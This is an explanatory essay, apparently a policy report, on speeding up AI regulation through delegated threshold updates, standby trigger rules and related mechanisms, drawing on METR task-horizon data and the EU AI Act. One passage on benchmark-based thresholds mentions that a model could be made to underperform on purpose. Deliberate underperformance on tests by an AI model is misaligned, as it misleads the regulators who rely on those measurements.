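# Legal mechanisms for regulating fast-improving AI more quickly

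## Why the time law takes matters when AI improves quickly

Governments mostly regulate artificial intelligence (AI) as they regulate everything else. A legislature passes a bill, officials write the detailed rules, and companies get time to comply. This often takes years. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now release new models every few months, and one common measure of what those models can do doubles about every four months. Several legal mechanisms could shorten the delay. For instance, a legislature can let an agency change a number in a statute, or pass a rule now that takes effect only when tests show that models have reached a certain level of capability.

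A rule's description of the models it covers can become outdated before the rule passes. Suppose that in January 2026 a legislator had drafted extra safety duties for models at the frontier of software work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could then complete the longest tasks of any model measured. It succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a human engineer five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which is less time than a bill can spend in committee, and its estimated task length at the same success rate was about twelve hours.

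An outdated rule can be too strict or too weak. It may cover models that have since become ordinary, so that small companies have to meet requirements meant for developers of the most advanced ones. Or it may require tests for the dangers of older models but not for what newer models can do.

### Five steps of response time

Response time is the time between a change in AI capability and the point when a legal duty is in force and developers obey it. It has five steps. First, somebody notices that models can do something new. Second, legislators or officials decide how to respond. Third, they give that decision legal force through a vote, a regulation or an order. Fourth, developers comply, which may mean hiring staff, running tests or rebuilding a security system. Fifth, a regulator checks that they have complied. The steps can overlap, since developers sometimes start work before a duty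 binds them, but none can be skipped.

Noticing that AI has improved is hard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model and does not measure every model, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With the tasks used for that page, time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that capabilities got harder to measure as they grew.

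Outsiders also depend on what developers let them publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even specialists who follow the field closely fall behind it. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would handle 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

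Checking whether developers comply also takes time. Where rules depend on how much computation a developer used, regulators rely on the developer's own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical means of verifying those figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Meters built into the chips could provide a way to verify them, but Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips carried them.

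Five legal mechanisms act on different parts of this sequence.

| Mechanism | What it is | Steps it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | Authority that a legislature gives to an executive body to change specified parts of a law | Giving legal force |
| Standby rule | A rule that a legislature enacts in advance and that has no effect until a stated condition, the trigger, occurs | Deciding and giving legal force, since both happen beforehand |
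| Emergency power | Authority to issue binding orders at once, with review coming afterwards | Deciding and giving legal force |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it | Deciding, when an old rule needs replacing |
| State capacity | The staff, information, access, equipment and practised procedures a government needs to use its powers | Noticing and checking |

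Unlike the other mechanisms, a sunset clause doesn't speed up a first response. It sets a date by which legislators must review a rule, which limits how long an outdated rule can survive through neglect. The table lists little that shortens the time developers need to comply. Standby rules help somewhat, because developers can read the duty years ahead and prepare. An emergency order can also demand something quick, such as withdrawing a model. But if the duty is to build better security, legal mechanisms can't shorten the work itself.

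### The task horizon and its doubling time

How much a delay matters depends on how fast models improve, and the usual yardstick for that is METR's task horizon. It is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. (An agent is a model with tools that can take many actions in a row.)

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts to get each task's length. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

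The time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

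*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out the best doubling-time figures with error bars, which come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 series. Since 2023 the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every 196 days (162 to 223). METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which is a fair round number to calculate with.

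The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested possibility that could change the doubling time too.

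The pace of improvement may not stay constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* shows that progress on several measures of capability sped up around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, though perhaps only in fields like programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Progress may have accelerated again since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment used an index of benchmark scores rather than the task horizon, so its result can't be directly combined with the four-month figure, but it suggests that four months may already be too long.

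### How much capability grows during a delay

If capability doubles every *d* months and a legal response takes *L* months, then capability grows during the delay by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times during a 24-month delay, a 64-fold increase. A five-hour horizon would grow to 320 hours, or eight working weeks, if the trend held.

Because *d* is in the exponent, moderate uncertainty about it creates large uncertainty about the result. METR's central estimate of 131 days gives a factor of about 48 over the same two years, and the ends of its confidence interval give about 23 and 113. The slower long-run figure of 196 days gives 13. If the recent doubling of pace at Anthropic applied fully to the task horizon, which nobody has shown, *d* would be two months and the factor would be 4,096.

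The formula also gives the time before capability grows by a factor of *G*, which is *d* × log₂(*G*) months. If a legislator wants a duty to bind before models become more than four times as capable as the ones that prompted it, all five steps together can take no more than two doubling times, or eight months. Every four months saved, in any step, halves the growth factor, so cutting a 24-month response to 12 months reduces it from 64 to 8. A power to change a rule overnight therefore achieves little if officials take a year to notice the problem and developers take another year to comply.

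The formula measures capability, not harm. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Harm depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves. A particular danger may appear suddenly once models pass some level of skill, or never appear.

Equal jumps in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length at a nearly regular rate. The leading models are now well past 30 minutes, so the problem affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

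METR's standard tasks are also self-contained, with answers that a computer can score. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. The formula with *d* = 4 therefore suits a rule about AI and hacking better than a rule about, for example, AI and legal advice.

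### Compute thresholds as a proxy for capability

Both the EU's AI Act and the October 2023 US executive order on AI (which a later order revoked in January 2025) used compute thresholds to single out powerful models. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and developers of models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

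Ansari gives three reasons why computation is a more practical target for regulation than capability, which legislators would presumably prefer to regulate directly. Computation is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, meaning that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and it is quantifiable. A developer can also estimate how much computation it will use before training begins, whereas a capability test needs a model to test and may give a very wide range. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so wide that a company could hardly tell from it whether its model was over a legal threshold.

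A fixed threshold for training computation goes out of date quickly. By Ansari's account, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, and many more models cross the threshold. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in task horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. A computation threshold misses that part of the growth. Developers can also stay under the threshold by distillation, which is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

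So a fixed threshold eventually covers models that no longer need special attention and misses some that do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to provide ways to update the values, and to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

### Who wants faster mechanisms and who doubts them

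The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, takes a moderate position. It backs no particular bill, and its principles centre on transparency, outside evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and the reporting of harmful incidents. The last principle includes giving policymakers ways to adapt thresholds as the technology changes. Mowshowitz is far more alarmed, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts AI systems that fully automate their own improvement less than a year away. On that view, even a quick statute could come too late, and governments need the ability to stop developers outright.

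Some of the doubt is about how fast AI is improving. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use in their own research. At 80% success, Naam's reconstruction of the trend gives a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and matching them reduces it to 33 times. The METR figure is also inferred from another index, not measured directly. Still, a factor of 33 is large, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that holds for real work in general, *d* is longer than four months and a slow law does less harm than the benchmark figures suggest.

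Other critics accept that AI is improving quickly but object to making law faster in response. Legislatures are slow partly because they hear from the people a rule will bind, and because their members have to defend the result to voters. An agency that acts within weeks, on early and noisy measurements, gives up some of this consultation and accountability and may get the rule wrong.

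## Letting an agency update the thresholds

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a delegated power over AI thresholds. It sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and authorizes the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change it. Supporters of this arrangement want the legislature to decide what the rule is for and what companies must do, and an expert body to keep the numbers current.

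Supporters of letting an agency update the thresholds argue that a fixed threshold covers more developers each year, although no legislator voted for that. Someone has to adjust the number just to preserve what the legislature chose. Passing a new bill takes a long time and lets everyone who lost the argument about the duties reopen it. If an agency adjusts the number instead, the legislature can stay in control by keeping a veto over each change and the right to take the power back.

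Supporters also argue that updating thresholds needs people who work on it continuously. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, whose staff would build up technical knowledge that an occasional committee could not. The study adds that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models changed the field.

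The AI Act's legislators accepted much of this reasoning. In *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, they describe the number as an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and industry. When Parliament and Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, few models were above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5 × 10^25, so the threshold was about half the compute used for GPT-4 and a fifth of that used for Gemini, both leading models at the time.

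### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models count as systemic-risk models, the Act's strictest tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111 defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as those models improve. The law also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but this threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

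Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which lets it change specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Updating the thresholds is therefore a duty, but the Commission judges when an update is necessary. The Commission can also change the Act's list of high-risk uses of AI itself (European Commission, 2025), and it must review that list every year. Article 51 sets no such schedule for the thresholds.

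The European Commission's *Article 97* page lists the conditions on this power. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states. It then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. They have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. Either can block the act by objecting, but they can't rewrite it. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

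With the task horizon doubling every four months, capability grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a three-month objection period and 2.8 during a six-month one. That is modest compared with the growth over the two years a bill would take, but capability also grows while the Commission decides on and drafts the update.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it at least nine months before the period ends. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either body can also revoke it at any time, with effect as early as the day after the decision is published. Revocation prevents further changes but leaves earlier ones in force. If Parliament regretted a new threshold after the objection period, restoring the old one would require another delegated act or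 a new law.

EU law lets legislators delegate only the "non-essential" elements of a statute, and courts enforce this limit. The delegation is easier to defend because the Act states the aim, the measure and the reasons for changing the threshold, though companies that have extra duties under the threshold may still see it as essential.

### Adding a single model

The Commission can also add individual models to the strictest tier without changing the threshold. Under the usual procedure, described on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know this shortly before the main training run begins, and that the run typically takes two to six months. The Commission should therefore hear about such a model well before it goes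 on sale. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the strictest tier.

If a model is below the threshold, or its developer hasn't reported it, the Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. It must consider seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. They include the model's size, its training data and computation, its benchmark results, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people use it. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The Commission can also amend these criteria by delegated act.

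The Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts prompt a designation by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the strictest tier. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The AI Office may then investigate, after informing the board of member-state representatives, but an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model.

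Designation can be much quicker than a delegated act, because Parliament and Council have no objection period. In an urgent case, the Commission can therefore tighten the rules for one model without waiting for anyone's consent. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new reasons. Designation can't loosen the rules for a whole class of models, because it only adds models to the tier.

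The drawback is that the Commission has to justify each designation separately. This is manageable for a single model, such as a small one with unusual hacking skills, but not for dozens a year. Erben and colleagues still think the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

### What the Commission has done with the power

The Commission has been slow to use its power over the threshold. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

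In February 2026 the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note. The list gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to.

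The AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the 2023 training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and this was the threshold in place when the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models six days later (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

In the meantime, the EU changed other parts of the Act by ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the amended text was in place by 27 July 2026. The package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and gave the Commission new delegated powers. The full legislative procedure took about eight months, and the threshold power went unused for longer than that. A deadline probably helped, because the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and any postponement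 had to be adopted before then. There was no comparable deadline for a decision on the threshold.

By autumn the Commission had assembled some of the people and evidence for a revision. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting on 16 November at which the AI Office presented a survey of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. By then the scientific panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. But a threshold that the Commission adopted in early December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or Council asked for more time.

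The delay has made the rules broader than their drafters intended, which directly burdens developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. It may also reduce safety indirectly, if officials spend time on ordinary models and have less left for the most capable ones. But changing the thresholds often makes it harder for companies, which plan training runs months ahead, to know which duties will apply. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range they expect future thresholds to fall in, so that developers can plan for a change before it applies to them.

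### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thinks took less but can't rule out. Variants built on the same base model don't count separately. The newest models on its list are from around mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is certainly higher.

These counts rest on rough estimates. Epoch AI puts only nine of the 33 in its high-precision class. When developers don't publish enough detail, it often estimates the figure from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its tests. An error of that size can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. The Commission is better placed to count these models, because developers must send it the information that shows a model has passed the threshold.

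Forecasts all show the number of models above 10^25 FLOP growing quickly, but they differ on the rate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models was written on the assumption that only about five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. One company can have several models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a tier with hundreds of models would no longer single out the most advanced.

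### Raising the threshold or lowering it

In the EU, the pressure has been to raise the threshold, whereas advocates of fast updating often assume that capability will outrun the rules and officials will need to tighten them. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think the current threshold captures many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

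Such a change would have large effects. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only two of those are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, would drop out, as would both models from France's Mistral. The Commission could still designate any of them individually, but the automatic presumption would no longer cover them. The Commission can use the same power to loosen a rule within months, as quickly as it can tighten one, and Article 97 gives Parliament and Council the same time to object in either case.

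Whether raising a threshold weakens the law depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues distinguish two purposes. A threshold meant to identify the models at the frontier, so that regulators see what is coming, has to rise as training runs grow, which they estimate at four- to fivefold a year. One meant to cover every model with a certain level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve.

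The two purposes soon require very different thresholds. To keep its place relative to the frontier, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP must rise 16- to 25-fold over two years, to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If we assume, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year, the threshold must instead fall to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period to keep covering that capability. The two results differ by a factor of between 64 and 100.

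A choice of that size is political, and an agency can't settle it by measuring more carefully. The AI Act mostly supports a threshold that tracks the frontier, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. That gives the French and German position a basis in the law, whatever the motive behind it. Erben and colleagues also favour tracking the frontier, and would aim for a threshold that captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They give two further reasons for raising the threshold over time: regulators can properly assess only a limited number of models, and society may learn to defend itself against abilities that were once dangerous.

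The last reason is the weakest as a general rule, because defences may improve against some uses of AI and hardly at all against others. If a model's skill at designing pathogens made it dangerous in 2025, it doesn't become safer when bigger models arrive in 2027. Erben and colleagues would handle older capabilities of this kind with other legal tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. That is reasonable if such tools exist and somebody uses them, but changing the threshold does nothing to ensure either.

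Even a threshold of 10^26 would soon be outdated. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, raising the threshold tenfold offsets only about a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 is over 200. If the Commission adopted the recommended threshold now, it would probably already cover more than the 10 to 20 models Erben and colleagues had in mind.

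An alternative is to set the threshold automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would then keep up with growth in computation without a new decision each time. But developers couldn't be sure what the threshold would be when they finished training, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose about its own runs. An automatic threshold also wouldn't account for better algorithms. Regular reviews are more predictable, though companies may time their projects around them. In the EU, if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period under Article 97 to six months, each threshold set by a twice-yearly review would take effect just as the next review was due.

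### When training computation is the wrong measure

Changing the threshold doesn't help if training computation stops being a good measure of what models can do. Erben and colleagues report that the link has already weakened. Developers used to get most of their gains from one long phase of pre-training. Now they also let models use more computation while answering a question (inference) and train them on material generated by other models. Recital 111 counts generating training data and later fine-tuning towards a model's total, but the computation a model uses to answer customers doesn't count because it isn't training.

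In the worst case, developers would keep using an old base model and greatly improve it with additional training that barely raised its total computation. No compute threshold would then work well, because one low enough to catch the improved models would also catch many harmless ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but thought it would make compute thresholds useless if it happened.

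Supporters of delegation can reply that Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by the same procedure, so it can change the measure as well as the threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that regulators combine a varied set of benchmarks, covering, for instance, science questions, mathematics and programming, into a single capability score. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, would find the pattern that best explains how scores vary across models, and that pattern would determine each benchmark's weight. The regulator would then pick a reference model to set the level that counts as high impact. They propose updating the whole scheme every six months.

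This measures capability more directly, but a company might make its model underperform on purpose, which the proposal tries to guard against. Benchmarks also become less useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, gives this as a reason not to rely fully on benchmarks yet. It supports computation as an imperfect measure for now, with a capability test as an alternative. Choosing a reference model also raises the same political question as choosing a threshold, since a stronger reference model means fewer companies have extra duties.

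Developers know how much computation they will use before they train a model, but they learn its benchmark scores only afterwards. A regulator could therefore use computation to decide which developers must report and benchmarks to decide which models stay in the strictest tier. Article 51 would allow this combination. The obstacle in 2026 was that the Commission had given work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority.

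### American versions, binding and advisory

In the United States, the main designs differ in whether an agency can change the law or only recommend a change. President Biden's October 2023 executive order took the first approach. It set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Because the scheme rested on an executive order, the next president could end it by issuing another order.

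California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety duties for large models, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's computation threshold by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. The EU's power to change its threshold has no such yearly deadline. California's threshold would have started at 10^26 operations, but the duties applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The agency could not have changed that minimum, so it could not have extended the duties to cheaper models, however capable they became. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections, which updating the threshold would not have met, was that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

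SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives an agency only an advisory role. The law also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

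New York's RAISE Act likewise sets its main figures in the statute. The version that Governor Hochul agreed to sign in December 2025 gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to carry out the law. An agency with such a general power can usually fill in details, but it can't replace a number in a statutory definition unless the statute allows it.

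| Design | Who acts | What the decision does |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | European Commission | Changes the threshold for all models, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU designation | European Commission | Puts one model in the strictest tier, with no objection period |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Would have changed the computation figure by regulation every year |
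| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Advises the legislature, which must pass a bill to change anything |

A recommendation can still save time, since legislators don't have to work out what has changed first. But the slowest step, legislation, remains. Suppose the Department of Technology recommends a new definition on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year. Ordinary California statutes take effect on the following 1 January, so the change would bind developers in January 2028. If the task horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have grown eightfold by then. An urgent bill can take effect at once, but only with a two-thirds majority.

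The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues that bills often lose their updating mechanisms because no one champions them. The incentives make this plausible. Companies lobby over the threshold that will apply to them next year, and safety groups lobby over the duties. A clause about how the threshold may change in five years matters less to either, so a legislator who needs votes can easily trade it away. Opponents have a reason to attack the clause because they can't know how a future agency will use it. The change in SB 53 from a binding power to a yearly recommendation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since legislators may have wanted to keep the decision for themselves.

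## Passing rules now that start when a measured trigger is met

A delegated power has no effect until officials use it, and the Commission hasn't yet changed its compute threshold. A standby rule avoids this problem because the legislature sets the duties in advance and they start when the trigger is met.

### Agreeing on a response while disagreeing about the future

The main argument for standby rules is that legislators can agree on what to do if something happens while they still disagree about whether it will. Suppose a set of duties would cost developers 20 units. The duties would prevent 100 units of harm if AI reaches a certain level of capability, and none otherwise. One legislator thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching that level, and another thinks 5%. If the duties start at once, the first legislator expects a net benefit of 60 − 20 = 40. The second expects 5 − 20 = −15 and votes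 no. If the duties start only when AI reaches that level, developers bear the cost only if the duties prevent harm. The first legislator then expects a net benefit of 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48 and the second expects 0.05 × (100 − 20) = 4, so both vote yes.

In general, an immediate duty is worth *pB* − *K*, where *p* is the chance that the capability arrives, *B* is the harm the duty prevents if it does, and *K* is the duty's cost. A standby duty is worth *p*(*B* − *K*), which is positive whenever *B* exceeds *K*, however small *p* is.

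The sceptic's support is weak, though. If running the tests costs 1 unit, the expected benefit falls from 4 to 3. A false alarm costs another 20 by imposing the duties needlessly, so the sceptic should vote no if the chance of one exceeds 15%. The argument also doesn't help when legislators disagree about how harmful the capability would be or which duties would help.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, an essay in the online Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Skladany proposes that legislators write sets of such rules for different outcomes. For example, extra unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich would start if job losses mount, and better sick leave would start if employment grows. For AI models themselves, Skladany favours triggers as well as sliding scales, which tighten a duty gradually as models improve. A trigger might forbid developers to train models on material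 about human psychological weaknesses once models reach a set benchmark score.

Skladany expects this approach to let governments act before a problem grows too large to manage, give politicians a reason to study several possible futures, and let developers know in advance which rules to expect. But the essay leaves open which benchmarks to use, what level should trigger the rules and who should do the measuring, and these are the hardest parts to get right. Rules triggered by job losses would also start only after people have lost their jobs, and someone would have to judge whether AI was the cause.

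OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already adopted a private version of this idea, called if-then commitments. These are pledges that if a model has a particular capability, a particular safeguard will be in place. In one example that Skladany quotes, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, added that the developer should delay the model if the safeguard isn't ready.

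Skladany calls these pledges promising but insufficient, because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough. A company can also rewrite its pledge when a rival gets ahead. A statute would fix these problems, but it would need more exact wording than most of the pledges, since a company facing a fine will contest vague terms.

### The parts of a standby rule

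A standby rule has six parts. The table lists them alongside an example draft rule for AI agents that can carry out long software and hacking projects.

| Part | What the drafters decide | Draft rule for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | The 50% task horizon on software and cybersecurity tasks that developers haven't seen |
| Measurer | Who runs the test and announces the result | A public testing institute, which repeats any result above the level on a second set of tasks |
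| Level | The value that starts the duties | 250 hours, or about six working weeks |
| Duties | What starts, and for whom | Developers of models at or above the level must protect them against theft, monitor what their agents do and submit new models for testing before any use, including in-house use |
| Lead time | How long developers have to comply | None for reporting incidents, six months for everything else |
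| Switch-off | How the duties end | A vote of the legislature, after the institute reports on whether defences have caught up |

The indicator is expensive to measure. For a horizon of 250 hours, the institute needs tasks of about that length and some longer ones, and people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. If 120 attempts average 250 hours at $100 an hour, they cost $3 million. Each attempt also takes at least six weeks, so the institute must commission them long before models reach that horizon. It could instead use expert estimates of the times, which are cheaper but less accurate. A horizon on software tasks is also little evidence of other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, which would need their own indicators.

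If the statute names a private body's published figure, that body could trigger the rule by revising its method, even if AI hasn't changed. METR has revised its task set several times. A public institute could have the same problem, so the law should require it to run the old and new methods side by side before switching. The statute could also require an official to find that the trigger has been met before the duty applies. US courts have long upheld laws that depend on such findings, but the official can delay making one.

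The trigger must be low enough to allow for testing, announcing the result and the lead time before the duties bind. Suppose legislators want the duties to bind before agents can complete projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Testing and announcing the result takes two months, and the lead time is six. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows fourfold in those eight months, so the trigger must be set at 500 hours. Halving it to 250 hours allows for the institute underestimating the horizon by a factor of two. If the trend has held since METR's estimate of twelve hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the best models are now at about 70 hours and will reach 250 around the middle of 2027.

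Legislators who write a standby rule have to guess which duties will be needed when it starts. In 2022 they would probably have written duties for chatbots that produce false or offensive text, which would have been little use against agents that break into computer networks. The further away the trigger level is, the more likely the duties are to be wrong when they start. Standby rules therefore suit dangers that are a few doublings away and have known remedies, such as better security against theft. For more distant dangers, a trigger could instead start a duty to report and to allow inspections, which is useful whatever the danger turns out to be.

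A long lead time gives developers a fair chance to comply, but AI capabilities can keep growing before the duties apply. The draft avoids some of this trade-off by setting different lead times for different duties. A developer can start reporting incidents the same week the trigger is met, whereas it may need months to rebuild its security.

The draft can't use the same indicator to end the duties, because the best models rarely become less capable. If the duties ended when the horizon dropped below 250 hours, they would probably never end. The danger could still shrink, for instance if software became much harder to attack, but someone has to judge whether it has, and the draft leaves that to a vote.

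### How an error in measurement becomes an error in timing

A trigger fires early if the test overestimates capability and late if it underestimates it. If capability doubles every *d* months and the estimate is wrong by a factor of *k*, the trigger fires

*d* × log₂(*k*) months

too early or too late, since this is how long capability takes to grow by a factor of *k*. With *k* = 2, the error is exactly one doubling time. At four months per doubling, a trigger that may be wrong by a factor of two either way can therefore fire at any point in an eight-month window.

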